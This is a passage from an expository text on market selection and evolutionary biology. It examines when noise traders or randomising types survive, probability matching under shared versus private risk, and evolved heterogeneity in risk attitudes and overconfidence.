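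Blume and Easley considered only the second answer relevant, because "infinities do not exist in real economies". They called the other limit "merely a mathematical artifact". Their conclusion does not depend on logarithmic utility, because changing a trader's aversion to proportional risks, γ, only divides the gap between the log growth rates in the table by γ (logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1). The chapter prints 1 − γ in place of γ, which would wrongly imply that the informed traders lose whenever γ is above one.

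They were right that any fixed group of noise traders eventually loses, but it may take a long time. Over ten tosses, more than half of the noise traders' expected wealth belongs to those who win at least nine times. Nearly 5 per cent of noise traders do, or about 46 in a group of a thousand, so the infinite group is a good guide even to a group of that size. Over a hundred tosses, about half of the expected wealth belongs to those who win at least 86 times, which only one trader in 77 million manages. A million noise traders would probably include nobody so lucky, and their total wealth would be far below the expected amount, so the infinite group is a bad guide over that many tosses.

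In *The Survival and Consequences of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, Jares (1998) used computer simulations and found the pattern that De Long and colleagues had described. When the traders did not affect returns, each noise trader was likely to go bankrupt, but they were very unlikely to all go bankrupt. This is consistent with Blume and Easley, since a group can avoid bankruptcy for a long time while its share of wealth falls.

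Blume and Easley's objection applies only partly to Kuhle. They left out the common shock to keep the model simple, so nothing in their market can ruin all the informed traders at once, and given enough time those traders win with probability one. Kuhle's maximisers do face such a shock. If his continuum is replaced with a finite population, the erring types die out too, but the maximisers still almost always die out first if the other types are large.

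### A market in which lucky traders displace informed ones

Having a very large number of traders can also change the result in a market where prices respond to what traders do. With finitely many traders, complete markets and a bounded supply of goods, economists have proved that traders with correct beliefs survive if they are as patient as the others. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, kept the other assumptions but allowed a continuum of traders with different beliefs. In some of these economies, the traders with correct beliefs vanish, meaning their consumption goes to zero.

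In Massari's main example, traders bet on draws from an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn along with a new one of the same colour. The skilled traders see what is in the urn before each draw, so they know the right odds. Each unskilled trader believes the chance of red is some fixed number and never changes this belief. All the unskilled traders are wrong, because the odds change with every draw, but together their beliefs cover every number between 0 and 1.

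As the urn fills up, each new ball makes less difference, and the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, the draws have the same probabilities as if this value had been picked at random at the start and then used as the chance of red in every draw. Some unskilled traders happen to believe that the chance of red is very close to this value. The unskilled group's wealth shifts to them, although nobody could have identified them in advance.

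Taken together, the unskilled traders' beliefs assign the right probability to every sequence of draws. The group is therefore as accurate as the skilled traders, and the outcome depends on which group saves more. Unskilled traders think the market is mispricing the bets, so they expect high returns on their savings. Higher expected returns give them a reason to save more, but also make them feel richer and want to consume more now. If γ is below one, the first effect is stronger, so the unskilled group saves more than the skilled one and eventually takes over. If γ is above one, the skilled traders take over, and if it equals one, both groups survive.

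The unskilled group takes over slowly. Suppose γ is ½, half of the draws are red, and both groups start with the same consumption, with the unskilled group's consumption spread evenly over its members. Under Massari's equations, the skilled traders then have about 15 per cent of total consumption after a hundred draws and 1.7 per cent after ten thousand.

Massari proved that, if everyone is equally patient, skilled traders can vanish in such economies only when three conditions hold. Some group must contain a continuum of beliefs, its members must have a γ of one or less, and the process that generates events must behave as if its parameters had been drawn at random from a continuous range. If the odds were fixed and the skilled traders knew them, no group of unskilled traders could displace the skilled ones.

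In the long run, the lucky traders nevertheless hold most of the wealth, and the number they believe in is close to the actual share of red balls in the urn. The prices of assets that pay out after the next draw therefore come to reflect the right odds. This is enough for an economist who uses the selection defence only to justify assuming accurate prices. But it doesn't show that the surviving traders understand how the odds behave, because they still believe that the odds never change and just happened to pick the right number.

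### When an infinite population is a fair approximation

Massari's result holds in a weaker form in a finite population. Suppose there are n unskilled traders with n different fixed beliefs, nature picks one of these beliefs at random as the truth, and n skilled traders know it was picked this way and learn from the draws. The skilled traders no longer vanish, but with γ = ½ they end up with only about 1/n as much consumption as the unskilled group, or 0.1% if n is 1,000. Massari therefore argued that the conflict between the finite and infinite results comes largely from asking whether a share is zero instead of how large it is.

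In an earlier draft, *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, Massari (2014) suggested that a continuum of traders is a good approximation when there have been too few trading periods to tell similar strategies apart. A thousand evenly spaced beliefs differ from their neighbours by about 0.001. Estimating a frequency that precisely takes something like a million draws, so for any shorter time a thousand traders behave much like a continuum. In general, the number of traders needed grows only with the square root of the number of draws.

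Kuhle's model requires far more agents, because an agent must get every choice right, not just the overall frequency. Massari drew the same distinction with an example of 2ᵗ traders, each certain of a different sequence of t fair coin tosses. One of them must be right, but the number of beliefs doubles with every toss. If the tosses continue forever, there are too many beliefs for the market to have an equilibrium.

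For growing incomes, the crossover time gives a rough test. In a nation of 300 million people whose incomes fluctuate independently with σ = 0.2 a year, the crossover time is almost a thousand years. *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy* (2020) confirms with a check of this kind that growth rates in a model population the size of a typical nation are close to those in an infinite one.

In Kuhle's model, whether the result holds in a finite population depends mostly on how often disasters occur. If P is 0.6 and each period is a year, a million φ = 0.6 agents will probably die out within a generation. If state 1 instead occurs once a century on average, the maximisers have a 40 per cent chance of dying out within 50 years, while a million agents who each choose B one time in a hundred have less than a 1 per cent chance.

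## How populations grow under shared and private risk

In a finite version of Kuhle's model, even the types that sometimes err die out, because they lose members every period and never replace them. Biologists had already studied a similar choice among organisms that reproduce. In 1982 W. S. Cooper and R. H. Kaplan argued that natural selection can favour genes that leave an important trait to chance, and called this "adaptive coin-flipping".

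Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, explained the idea with imaginary rabbits that live on dark ground. Snow covers the ground in half of all winters, and the rabbits cannot predict which ones. A white population triples in a year with a snowy winter and stays the same size in other years. A dark population does the reverse. Over ten years with five snowy winters, either population multiplies by 3⁵ = 243. But a population that starts every winter half white and half dark doubles every year, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Over ten years, it multiplies by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

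Ordinary inheritance would destroy this advantage. One snowy winter would leave the population three-quarters white, and if young rabbits inherited their parents' coat colours, it would stay that way until the next winter. Over the ten years, the white line, the dark line and the whole population would each multiply by 243. Cooper and Kaplan suggested that the genes might fix only the probability of each colour. Each rabbit's coat would then depend on something like a coin toss, and about half of every generation would be white, whatever the last winter was like.

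### Brennan and Lo's two-action model

In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) analysed the same problem for any choice between two actions. Each individual lives for one generation, chooses action a or b, and reproduces. In their main example, a yields three offspring in 60 per cent of generations and none in the rest, while b yields three when a yields none, and none otherwise. Offspring inherit their parent's probability f of choosing a, but each makes its own random choice. This is Kuhle's two-technology model with P = 0.6, except that a successful agent leaves three successors instead of one.

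Suppose first that conditions are the same for everyone in a generation. Let xa and xb be the numbers of offspring that the two actions yield. In a large type, a share f chooses a and the rest choose b, so the type multiplies by f·xa + (1 − f)·xb. Its log growth rate is the expected logarithm of this factor:

G(f) = E ln(f·xa + (1 − f)·xb)

In the example this becomes

G(f) = 0.6 × ln(3f) + 0.4 × ln(3(1 − f)) = ln 3 + 0.6 × ln f + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

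The slope of this curve is 0.6/f − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.6. The fastest-growing type therefore chooses each action as often as that action succeeds, a rule known as probability matching. Having three offspring per success doesn't move the peak, because it adds the same ln 3 to every type's growth rate. But the number of offspring does determine whether a type grows or shrinks. With one offspring per success, as in Kuhle's model, the f = 0.6 type typically shrinks to 0.51 of its size each period. With three, it typically grows by a factor of 3 × 0.51 = 1.53, and it breaks even at just under two.

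The table compares five types. The last two columns show the factor by which each type multiplies per generation in the long run, first when everyone shares the same conditions and then when each individual faces its own conditions.

| Type | Factor when a succeeds | Factor when b succeeds | Long-run factor, shared risk | Long-run factor, private risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 (always a) | 3 | 0 | dies out | 1.80 |
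| f = 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| f = 0.6 (matching) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| f = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| f = 0 (always b) | 0 | 3 | dies out | 1.20 |

Under shared risk, the matching type grows whichever action succeeds, so it no longer needs an infinite population to survive. A population of 100 has less than a one in 100 million chance of ever dying out. Kuhle's conclusion therefore holds for finite populations if survivors can reproduce fast enough. "Always a" still disappears in the first generation in which a fails, and some of the types that err survive.

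Once reproduction is included, a type can also die out because it errs too rarely. Under Kuhle's Proposition 1, a type that chooses the worse action once in a thousand times is as safe from extinction as any other, but in Brennan and Lo's example, only types with f between about 0.18 and 0.93 grow in the long run. The f = 0.95 type nearly triples in a good generation but shrinks to 15 per cent of its size in a bad one, and bad generations are too common for it to recover.

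### Why expected size misleads

Even under shared risk, "always a" has the largest expected size of any type. After ten generations its expected size is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times the original. But as with Kuhle's maximisers, that expected size comes entirely from the one history in 165 in which a never fails.

The f = 0.95 type never dies out all at once, but its expected size is just as misleading. The expected size grows by 77 per cent a generation, and after a hundred generations it is more than 10²⁴ times what it was at the start. But in about four histories out of five, the type is smaller by then than when it began. Nearly all of the expected size comes from a few histories with unusually many good generations, and a population, which lives through only one history, is unlikely to have one of these.

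Under private risk, expected size is the right guide to how a type grows. A large population of the "always a" type actually multiplies by 1.8 each time, while the matching type multiplies by 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.56. As in Kuhle's model with separate draws, selection favors the action that is best for the individual.

An individual cannot tell from its own chances which rule selection will favour, because that depends on whether others succeed or fail when it does. Shared risk also slows population growth. Brennan and Lo calculated that after 50 generations, the best type under private risk would be about 3,325 times as large as the best type under shared risk.

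### The exact condition for mixing

The example is extreme, since the wrong choice leaves no offspring at all. Brennan and Lo also found the general condition under which a mixture grows faster than either action alone. G(f) is a curve with a single peak. The peak lies strictly between 0 and 1 if the curve rises at f = 0 and falls at f = 1, and the slopes at those two points are:

slope at f = 0: E(xa/xb) − 1

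slope at f = 1: 1 − E(xb/xa)

Mixing therefore grows fastest exactly when

E(xa/xb) > 1 and E(xb/xa) > 1

If only the first inequality holds, "always a" grows fastest, and if only the second holds, "always b" does. Both can hold at once because each involves an average of ratios. If a yields three times as many offspring as b half the time and a third as many the other half, the average ratio of a's offspring to b's is (3 + ⅓) ÷ 2 = 1.67, and so is the average ratio of b's to a's.

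Cooper's rabbits illustrate the condition when one trait is inferior. Suppose dark rabbits only double in snowless years, while white ones still triple in snowy years. The average ratio of white to dark growth is (3 + ½) ÷ 2 = 1.75, and the average ratio of dark to white is (⅓ + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.17. Both exceed one, so a mixed population can still grow faster than one of a single color. The best mixture is three-quarters white, which multiplies by 298 in ten years, compared with 243 for an all-white population. But if dark rabbits grew by less than two-thirds in snowless years, the second ratio would fall below one and an all-white population would grow fastest. Snow falls in only half the winters, so the best proportion of white rabbits doesn't match the frequency of snow. Exact matching is best when individuals with the wrong trait leave no descendants, and nearly best when they leave very few.

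For Kuhle's argument the condition has a simple form. Suppose a is the right choice with probability P, and the right choice always yields r times as many offspring as the wrong one. Then mixing beats "always a" only if

r > P ÷ (1 − P)

Rare disasters favour variety only if they are almost total. Some mixture outgrows "always a" if the right choice is more than 1.5 times as good as the wrong one when P = 0.6, but it must be more than 99 times as good when P = 0.99. If a disaster came once in a hundred generations and left those who had chosen a with 2 per cent of their usual offspring, r would be only 50, and "always a" would still outgrow every mixture.

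No real population can grow by 53 per cent a generation forever. But if crowding reduces every type's offspring in the same proportion, the ratios in the condition and the ranking of the types stay the same.

A type can also spread its risks without its members choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues derived the same condition for a model in which each action exposes individuals to two shared factors, such as weather and predators, in different proportions. In that model, a type's growth depends only on its total exposure to each factor. A type whose members all divide their own exposure in the best proportion grows at the same rate as one whose members gamble on different actions. Randomising therefore substitutes for individual hedging, which Kuhle's entrepreneurs cannot do.

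### Partly shared risk and foresight

Most real risks are partly shared and partly private. A drought affects a whole district, but some farms have wells. Brennan and Lo therefore divided an individual's number of offspring into a shared part and a private part. In a type with many members, the private part averages out within each generation, so only its mean affects growth. The condition for mixing stays the same, except that xa and xb now stand for the average number of offspring under the given shared conditions.

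For instance, suppose that when a fails, each individual that chose it still has a separate 10 per cent chance of three offspring, and that the same holds for b. The wrong choice then yields 0.3 offspring on average, so r = 10. The best type still mixes, choosing a 62 per cent of the time. If the separate chance exceeds two-thirds, r falls below 1.5 and "always a" is best.

These calculations assume that individuals choose blindly. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) allowed choices to be correlated with their results and defined intelligence as this correlation. Suppose that each individual in the original example receives its own forecast, which is right 70 per cent of the time in either state. If all members of a type follow their forecasts, 70 per cent choose correctly in every generation and the type multiplies by 2.1. This is faster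 than both blind matching under shared risk (1.53) and "always a" under private risk (1.8).

The advantage depends on the forecasts being wrong for different individuals at different times. If everyone received the same forecast and followed it, the type would die out the first time the forecast was wrong. Foresight may also use biological resources. Brennan and Lo argued that attention, memory and planning do, which limits how much intelligence selection produces. In the example, if the ability to forecast reduced a parent's offspring by more than 27 per cent, the blind-matching type would grow faster.

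### Choosing between a safe and a risky option

When one option is safe, shared risk favours caution. In an example from *The Origin of Behavior*, one action yields three offspring for certain and the other yields two or four with equal probability. Both average three, so the types that choose them grow equally fast under private risk. Under shared risk, the gambling type typically multiplies by 2 × 4 = 8 over two generations, while the safe type multiplies by 3 × 3 = 9. After 20 generations, the safe type is typically more than three times as large as the gambling type.

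Under the general condition, always choosing a safe option is best if it yields at least the ordinary average of the risky results, which is 3 here. Always gambling is best if the safe option yields no more than the harmonic mean of those results, which is one divided by the average of ½ and ¼, or 2.67. Between these two values, a mixture grows fastest. If the safe option yielded 2.8, for example, the best type would gamble 58 per cent of the time.

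If a gamble can leave nothing, its harmonic mean is zero, so a type should never rely on it completely. A simple example quantifies Kuhle's remarks about a safe option. Suppose the safe option yields exactly one offspring, and the risky one yields three with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. A type that always plays safe stays constant in number. The fastest-growing type gambles 40 per cent of the time and grows by 16 per cent a generation. After 50 generations the fastest-growing type has multiplied by more than 1,600, so the cautious type has survived but makes up a tiny part of the population.

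Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, asked what attitudes to risk would evolve in individuals who face such choices. Selection favours individuals who maximise their expected offspring in a stable environment, but in a randomly changing one it favours those who are more willing to take private risks than shared ones. The choices of this second group violate standard expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker considers only their own results and how likely each one is.

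Robson found that the favoured type may even choose a gamble that is worse for the individual in every respect. Suppose two gambles each have two equally likely outcomes. The first yields two or four offspring, with a separate draw for each individual. The second yields an average of 2.1 or 4.1, with one draw for everyone. The second gamble is better for any individual, but a type that takes the first grows by a factor of 3 per generation, while a type that takes the second grows by a factor of only √(2.1 × 4.1) ≈ 2.93.

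Disasters make the difference much larger. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, considered a catastrophe that strikes in one year out of a hundred and kills 97 per cent of the population. It adds about one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death but lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Individuals who looked only at their own risk of death would greatly underestimate the catastrophe's effect on their type.

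### When births are spread over time

Robson's result depends partly on how the model treats time. In his model and in Brennan and Lo's, each generation is born, reproduces and dies as a group. Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes, in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), studied a population in which births and deaths happen continuously, so a change in the environment alters the rate of growth. If the population grows at 2 per cent a year half the time and at 6 per cent the other half, its long-run rate is the plain average, 4 per cent, so shared risk carries no penalty.

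*Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) showed that the two results don't conflict, because they compare a gamble with different riskless alternatives. The shared gamble multiplies a population by two or by four with equal probability, so the growth rate is either ln 2 = 0.69 or ln 4 = 1.39. The average rate is 1.04, equivalent to multiplying by a steady 2.83. The population therefore grows as fast in the long run under the gamble as it would at a steady 2.83, but more slowly than it would at a steady 3.

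Whether mixing helps depends on when individuals must commit to an action. Suppose they can switch between actions at any time and births follow immediately. A type then grows at the rate f·ra + (1 − f)·rb, where ra and rb are the current growth rates from the two actions. The long-run average of this rate is linear in f, so it is best to always choose the action with the higher average growth rate. Mixing helps when individuals must commit before they know the conditions and then wait for the result, as a rabbit does with its winter coat.

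Robatto and Szentes treated sudden disasters separately from ordinary changes in the environment, and found that selection does make individuals less tolerant of shared risk when the risk is a disaster. Kuhle's model fits this case because everyone who chose the wrong technology dies at the same moment.

Robson and Samuelson found that the difference between shared and private risk generally returns once fertility and mortality depend on age. If individuals cannot reproduce until a certain age, and all adults' fertility rises and falls together, the population grows more slowly than it would if fertility stayed at its average. The delay before adulthood has much the same effect as the gap between generations in the simpler models. But for rare shifts in the environment, they identified conditions under which shared risk to the fertility of the young raises the growth rate, while shared risk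 to the fertility of the old lowers it. Shared risk to mortality raises it at both young and old ages. Robson and Robalino concluded that theory alone cannot decide which model best describes our ancestors, and turned to experiments on whether people dislike shared risks more than private ones.

### Luck that runs in families

Private risk favours the individually best action only if each newcomer's luck is independent of its parent's. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, by Yuval Heller and Arthur Robson, examines what happens when offspring inherit their parents' luck. For example, a daughter may learn a good foraging technique from her mother, or a family may stay in a fertile valley for generations.

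Suppose each family has an even chance of drawing two or four offspring per individual and keeps its draw for two generations. Half the families then multiply by 2 × 2 = 4 and the other half by 4 × 4 = 16, so the population multiplies by 10 on average. It would multiply by 9 if every individual made a fresh private draw, the same as with a certain three offspring each, and typically by 8 if the whole population shared one draw each generation. Inherited luck leads to faster growth than no risk at all, because the lucky families have more offspring, who are lucky too. If each family kept its draw for ten generations, the population would grow by a factor of about 3.73 a generation, close to the luckiest families' factor of four.

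Heller and Robson proved a general version of this for continuous reproduction. When individuals inherit their birth rates and occasionally draw new ones, the population grows faster than the average rate in the lottery but slower than the highest. In one of their examples, the birth rate is 5 per cent a year with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, which averages 0.5 per cent. If λ is the yearly rate at which individuals draw again, the growth rate x solves

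x = λ × 0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (λ + x − 0.05)

With a new draw every ten years on average, x is about 0.9 per cent. With one every 50 years, x is about 3.3 per cent, more than six times the lottery's average.

A type that makes the individually best choice can therefore be outgrown even when unrelated individuals face completely separate risks. Suppose the alternative to this lottery is a certain birth rate of 2 per cent. That is four times the lottery's average, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants the most offspring on average. But if a family's luck lasts 50 years on average, the type that gambles grows faster. Heller and Robson suggested that this is why otherwise cautious people like gambles with a small chance of a very large prize.

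They concluded that correlation between parent and offspring speeds up growth, while correlation between members of the same generation slows it down. Inheritance did not help Cooper's rabbits, because all white rabbits live through the same winters and a white family's success therefore changes with the weather.

If all members of a family draw new luck at the same time, the advantage again depends on the size of the population. Each family then faces its own shared risk and may be certain to die out eventually, even though an infinite population of such families would keep growing. Heller and Robson simulated finite populations, starting with 3,000 individuals in 300 families. Half the families began with a birth rate of 2 per cent a year and half with zero, and everyone had a 1.4 per cent yearly risk of death. For an infinite population, the theory predicted growth of 0.014 per cent a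 year, whereas a fully shared risk would have caused a decline of 0.4 per cent a year.

The result depended on how often individuals moved to another family and took on its luck. When they moved only a hundredth or a twentieth as often as families drew new luck, most of the population ended up in one or two successful families. In the runs Heller and Robson described in detail, such populations grew for a couple of thousand years, then declined and died out when their dominant families' luck changed. When individuals moved at least a quarter as often as families drew new luck, no family dominated, and the population grew at about the predicted rate.

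## Which distribution of behaviour survives

In the models with reproduction, one type usually outgrows all the others. Kuhle instead described competition as leaving "a unique distribution of irrational players". He was answering the complaint that irrationality has too many forms to serve as a benchmark. If selection always left the same distribution of irrational behaviour, economists could use that distribution as the benchmark instead of rationality. But Proposition 1 only identifies which types still have members, and does not give each type's share of the population.

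A distribution of irrational players could be a mix of types, where agents follow different rules, or a mix of actions, where they may all follow the same rule and still choose differently. Suppose half of the entrepreneurs in one population always choose technology A and half always choose B, while in another population everyone tosses a fair coin each period. Both populations begin with half their members using each technology. But once state 0 occurs, the population with fixed habits has only A users left, and it dies out the next time state 1 occurs, whereas a continuum of coin-tossers never dies out.

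### The shares in Kuhle's model

Kuhle did not calculate the shares of the types, but they follow from his assumptions. At the start, all values of φ between 0 and 1 are equally common. The density of agents at each value of φ is then proportional to the fraction of that type still present, which after k occurrences of state 0 in t periods is

φᵏ × (1 − φ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ

Statisticians call this a Beta distribution, and its average and spread have simple formulas:

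average φ: m = (k + 1) ÷ (t + 2)

variance of φ: m × (1 − m) ÷ (t + 3)

The following table applies them to histories in which state 0 occurs in exactly 60 per cent of periods.

| Periods | Average φ | Standard deviation of φ | Agents with φ between 0.5 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.137 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.048 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.015 | almost 100% |

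The population concentrates around φ = P, the probability-matching rule. After 100 periods, agents with φ = 0.5 are only 13 per cent as common as those with φ = 0.6, and after 1,000 periods there are fewer than two of them for every billion with φ = 0.6. Kuhle was right that every type between 0 and 1 still has members, but most become extremely rare. After 100 periods, agents with φ = 0.999 are rarer than those with φ = 0.6 by a factor of about 10⁹¹.

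Agents' actions stay mixed even as their types converge. The share of agents who choose A equals the average φ, so after 1,000 periods about 60 per cent choose A and 40 per cent choose B. Differences between types account for a third of the variance in choices at the start, but only about 1 per cent after 100 periods. The rest of the variance then comes from agents who follow nearly the same rule but happen to choose differently.

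The surviving distribution is unique only in the long run, when it has narrowed to the single rule of choosing A with probability P. Before then, it depends on which types were present at the start and how often each state has occurred. If state 0 had occurred 65 times in the first 100 periods instead of 60, for example, the average φ would be 0.647. Kuhle therefore has a definite benchmark, but not a distribution of different rules.

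A statistician who started with no idea how often state 0 occurs, and then kept count, would arrive at the same Beta distribution for its probability. The population therefore comes to reflect the odds, although no agent in it knows them or learns anything.

If disasters are rare, the survivors come very close to maximising. Suppose P is 0.99 and state 0 occurs 100 times in a row. The average φ is then 0.990, so about one agent in a hundred chooses B. When state 1 occurs, it eliminates 99 per cent of the population, and the survivors choose B about twice as often as the population did before. Further periods of state 0 reduce the share choosing B, which settles at about 1 per cent over a long history.

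A finite version of Kuhle's population would die out before its types had narrowed much. If a million agents started evenly spread over the types, typically one or none would be left after 20 periods, when the standard deviation of φ is still about 0.10. If successful agents leave several successors, as they do in Brennan and Lo's model, the narrowing can continue and the shares in the table stay the same.

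The calculation also applies to Kuhle's account of disagreement, in which each family passes on a probability of believing that A is the better bet. Selection would push all families towards the same probability. People would still disagree, but if each parent had several children, siblings would eventually disagree with each other as much as strangers do.

### Variety through mutation

All of this assumes that agents pass on their φ exactly. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (Brennan, Lo and Zhang, 2018) drops this assumption from the two-action model. There is a finite list of types, such as f = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A child usually has its parent's f, but with a small probability ε it mutates and is equally likely to have any of the other values. As before, the agents choose without any information about the environment.

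When inheritance is exact, one type's share approaches 100 per cent, but mutation keeps adding members to every type from the others. If there are eleven types and ε is 1 per cent, each type receives 0.1 per cent of every other type's offspring in each generation. Brennan and colleagues proved that all types then grow at the same long-run rate, although their shares continue to fluctuate with the environment. If this common rate is positive and the population starts out large, it is very unlikely that any type will disappear for good.

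This also applies to f = 1, the type Kuhle called rational, so the permanent extinction of maximisers depends on exact inheritance as well as shared risk.

Mutation slows growth if the odds stay the same, because some children of the best type end up with a worse rule. The reduction is at most about 1 per cent a generation when ε is 1 per cent. But mutation can speed up growth if the environment switches between long regimes that favour different actions.

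In their simplest example there are only two types, "always a" and "always b". Action b never produces offspring in one regime, and action a never does in the other. Without mutation, the first regime eliminates one type and the second eliminates the other. With mutation, only the share ε that has just mutated can reproduce when the regime changes. In every other generation, the mutants are the ones who leave no offspring. If a regime lasts T generations and each success yields x offspring, the population multiplies over that regime by

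ε × (1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹ × xᵀ

Growth is fastest when ε = 1/T. With regimes of ten generations and three offspring per success, the best mutation rate is 10 per cent, and the population grows by a factor of about 2.17 a generation. The factor is 1.88 at a mutation rate of 1 per cent, and 1.5 at 50 per cent, when each child is equally likely to show either behaviour.

Brennan and colleagues showed that when regimes vary randomly in length and both kinds last equally long on average, the best mutation rate is one divided by the average length. They took this to mean that selection adjusts the amount of irrational behaviour to the instability of the environment. In simulations with eleven types, the best rate also generally fell as regimes grew longer. It was zero when both regimes favoured the same action or similar mixtures, and close to zero when one regime was much shorter than the other and the less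 suitable action still left some offspring.

Brennan and colleagues suggested that new firms are like mutants, so a volatile business such as hedge funds should have more entrants than a stable one such as car manufacturing. The comparison is weak because founders, unlike mutations, can respond to the market before they enter. If they all see the same opportunity and copy the same successful firm, many new firms may bring little new behaviour.

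### One type with different attitudes to risk

Differences between agents can also last if a single genotype produces different kinds of individual. Among Cooper and Kaplan's rabbits, for example, chance determines the coat colour of individuals with the same genotype. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) applies the idea to people's attitudes to risk.

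In their model, everyone in a generation faces the same choice between a safe option and a gamble, and the gamble turns out the same way for all who take it. Suppose the safe option yields one offspring, while the gamble yields an average of 4 in a good generation and ¼ in a bad one, with good and bad generations equally likely. If everyone has the same attitude to risk, they all choose alike, and the long-run growth factor per generation is 1 whether they play safe or gamble, because √(4 × ¼) = 1. But if half of them gamble, the population multiplies by 2.5 in a good generation and by 0.625 in a bad one, so the long-run growth factor is √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25.

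A rule that randomises could produce the same result, but the right probability of gambling is different for every gamble, so agents would have to work it out each time. They would also have to prefer randomising to taking either option outright, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. Heller and Nehama proposed instead that agents differ in how cautious they are and each takes the option they prefer, so more of them take a gamble when it is more attractive.

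They proved that in the fastest-growing population, these attitudes range from risk neutrality to valuing a gamble at its harmonic mean, which gives great weight to bad outcomes. Risk-neutral agents gamble whenever the average result is better than the safe option. In the example, the average is 2.125 offspring and the harmonic mean is 0.47, so the boldest agents would gamble if the safe option yielded less than 2.125, and the most cautious only if it yielded less than 0.47. The agents disagree only when the safe option yields between these two amounts, which is also when a mixture of safe and risky choices grows fastest.

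The exact distribution between the limits is complicated, and the agents in the middle do not maximise expected utility. But a much simpler distribution works almost as well. Heller and Nehama spread γ, which again measures aversion to proportional risks, evenly between 0 and 2. An agent with γ = 0 is risk-neutral, one with γ = 1 has logarithmic utility, and one with γ = 2 values gambles at their harmonic mean.

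This rule also gives nearly the right share of gamblers for the earlier gamble between two and four offspring. When the safe option yields 2.8, the population grows fastest if 58 per cent of it gambles. Agents prefer the gamble if their γ is below about 1.17, and when γ is spread evenly from 0 to 2, about 58 per cent of agents are below that value.

Heller and Nehama compared the distributions in a simulation of 10.7 million choices with randomly drawn odds and payoffs. If all agents were risk-neutral, the population's growth factor per generation was 7.7 per cent below the best possible. The shortfall was 7.6 per cent if they all used the harmonic mean and 2.1 per cent if they all had logarithmic utility. With γ spread evenly between 0 and 2, it was only 0.14 per cent. At these rates, the population with the even spread would grow about seven times as much as the logarithmic one over a hundred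 generations. Heller and Nehama conjectured that the remaining 0.14 per cent is too small to justify the mental effort of a more complicated rule, but they did not formally model that effort.

The result requires that an agent's γ does not depend on its parent's. If bold parents had bold children and cautious parents had cautious ones, the advantage would disappear, as it does when Cooper's rabbits inherit their coat colour. In the example with four or a quarter, neither line would grow in the long run.

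Agents in this model have to know more than Kuhle's erring entrepreneurs. They must understand the odds and payoffs and distinguish shared risks from private ones, because selection makes them neutral towards private risks. But they needn't know what anyone else is doing. The biologist John McNamara showed in 1995 that a population also reaches the best mixture if each agent maximises its own share of the generation's offspring. Heller and Nehama considered such maximising implausible for most of our evolutionary past, since agents would have to know how the whole population was behaving.

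The population would make the same choices if each agent drew a new attitude to risk for every decision. No one would then be permanently bold or cautious, but the population would grow just as fast, so selection on growth alone would not favour either arrangement.

Heller and Nehama cited life-insurance data in which about 80 per cent of people have a γ between 0 and 2. This support is weaker than it seems, because life insurance mostly covers private risks, towards which the model implies people should be neutral. Heller and Nehama thought that people might also apply their inherited attitudes to gambles over money, but that would not explain why they apply the attitudes meant for shared risks to private ones. The model also allows only one risky option at a time. With several, agents who were all equally bold could still diversify by choosing different gambles, a case Heller and Nehama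 left for later research.

### Overconfidence as a way to diversify

A population can also diversify if everyone has the same bias. In *Overconfidence and Diversification* (2014), Heller argued that a risk-averse principal, such as an employer or investor, may prefer people who overestimate the accuracy of their private information, because they help to spread shared risk.

For example, suppose a company has 100 branch managers who each want their own branch to succeed. Each can follow the same standard forecast, which is right in 70 per cent of years, or rely on their own judgement. The worst managers are right half the time and the best 70 per cent of the time, with the rest spread evenly in between, and their mistakes are independent. Managers who know how good they are will all follow the forecast. All 100 branches then succeed together in seven years out of ten and fail together in the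 other three.

Suppose each manager overestimates their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Those who are right more than 55 per cent of the time will think they can beat the forecast. About 75 managers therefore rely on their own judgement, and they are right 62.5 per cent of the time on average. About 72 branches succeed when the forecast is right and 47 when it is wrong. The average number of successes falls from 70 to 64, but the company no longer has years in which every branch fails.

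If the owner instead ordered 75 managers picked at random to ignore the forecast, they would be right only 60 per cent of the time, because some of them would have poor judgement. Overconfidence works better here because it leads the managers with the best information to ignore the forecast, even if the owner cannot tell who they are.

The managers in this example all have the same bias, but their choices vary because they have different information. Overconfidence spreads risk only if people are overconfident about different things. If the managers all overrated the same consultant's advice, they would all follow the consultant instead of the forecast.

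Heller also gave the model an evolutionary interpretation. Shared failures reduce a lineage's long-run growth more than private ones do, so selection can favour a bias that makes the lineage's members rely on their own information. In a 2010 working paper, Heller presents overconfidence as the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the model, meaning that a small group with any other level of confidence could not spread through the population. In the same paper, Heller argues that overconfidence can leave everyone better off. In the branch example, however, the managers who trust themselves lower their own chances of success, and only the owner benefits.

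Overconfidence can evolve without shared risk, so its prevalence is not evidence that selection favours diversification. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) models individuals who claim a resource if they believe they are stronger than their rival. These individuals neither seek nor avoid risk, and overconfidence can benefit them on average because it leads them to claim resources they would otherwise give up.

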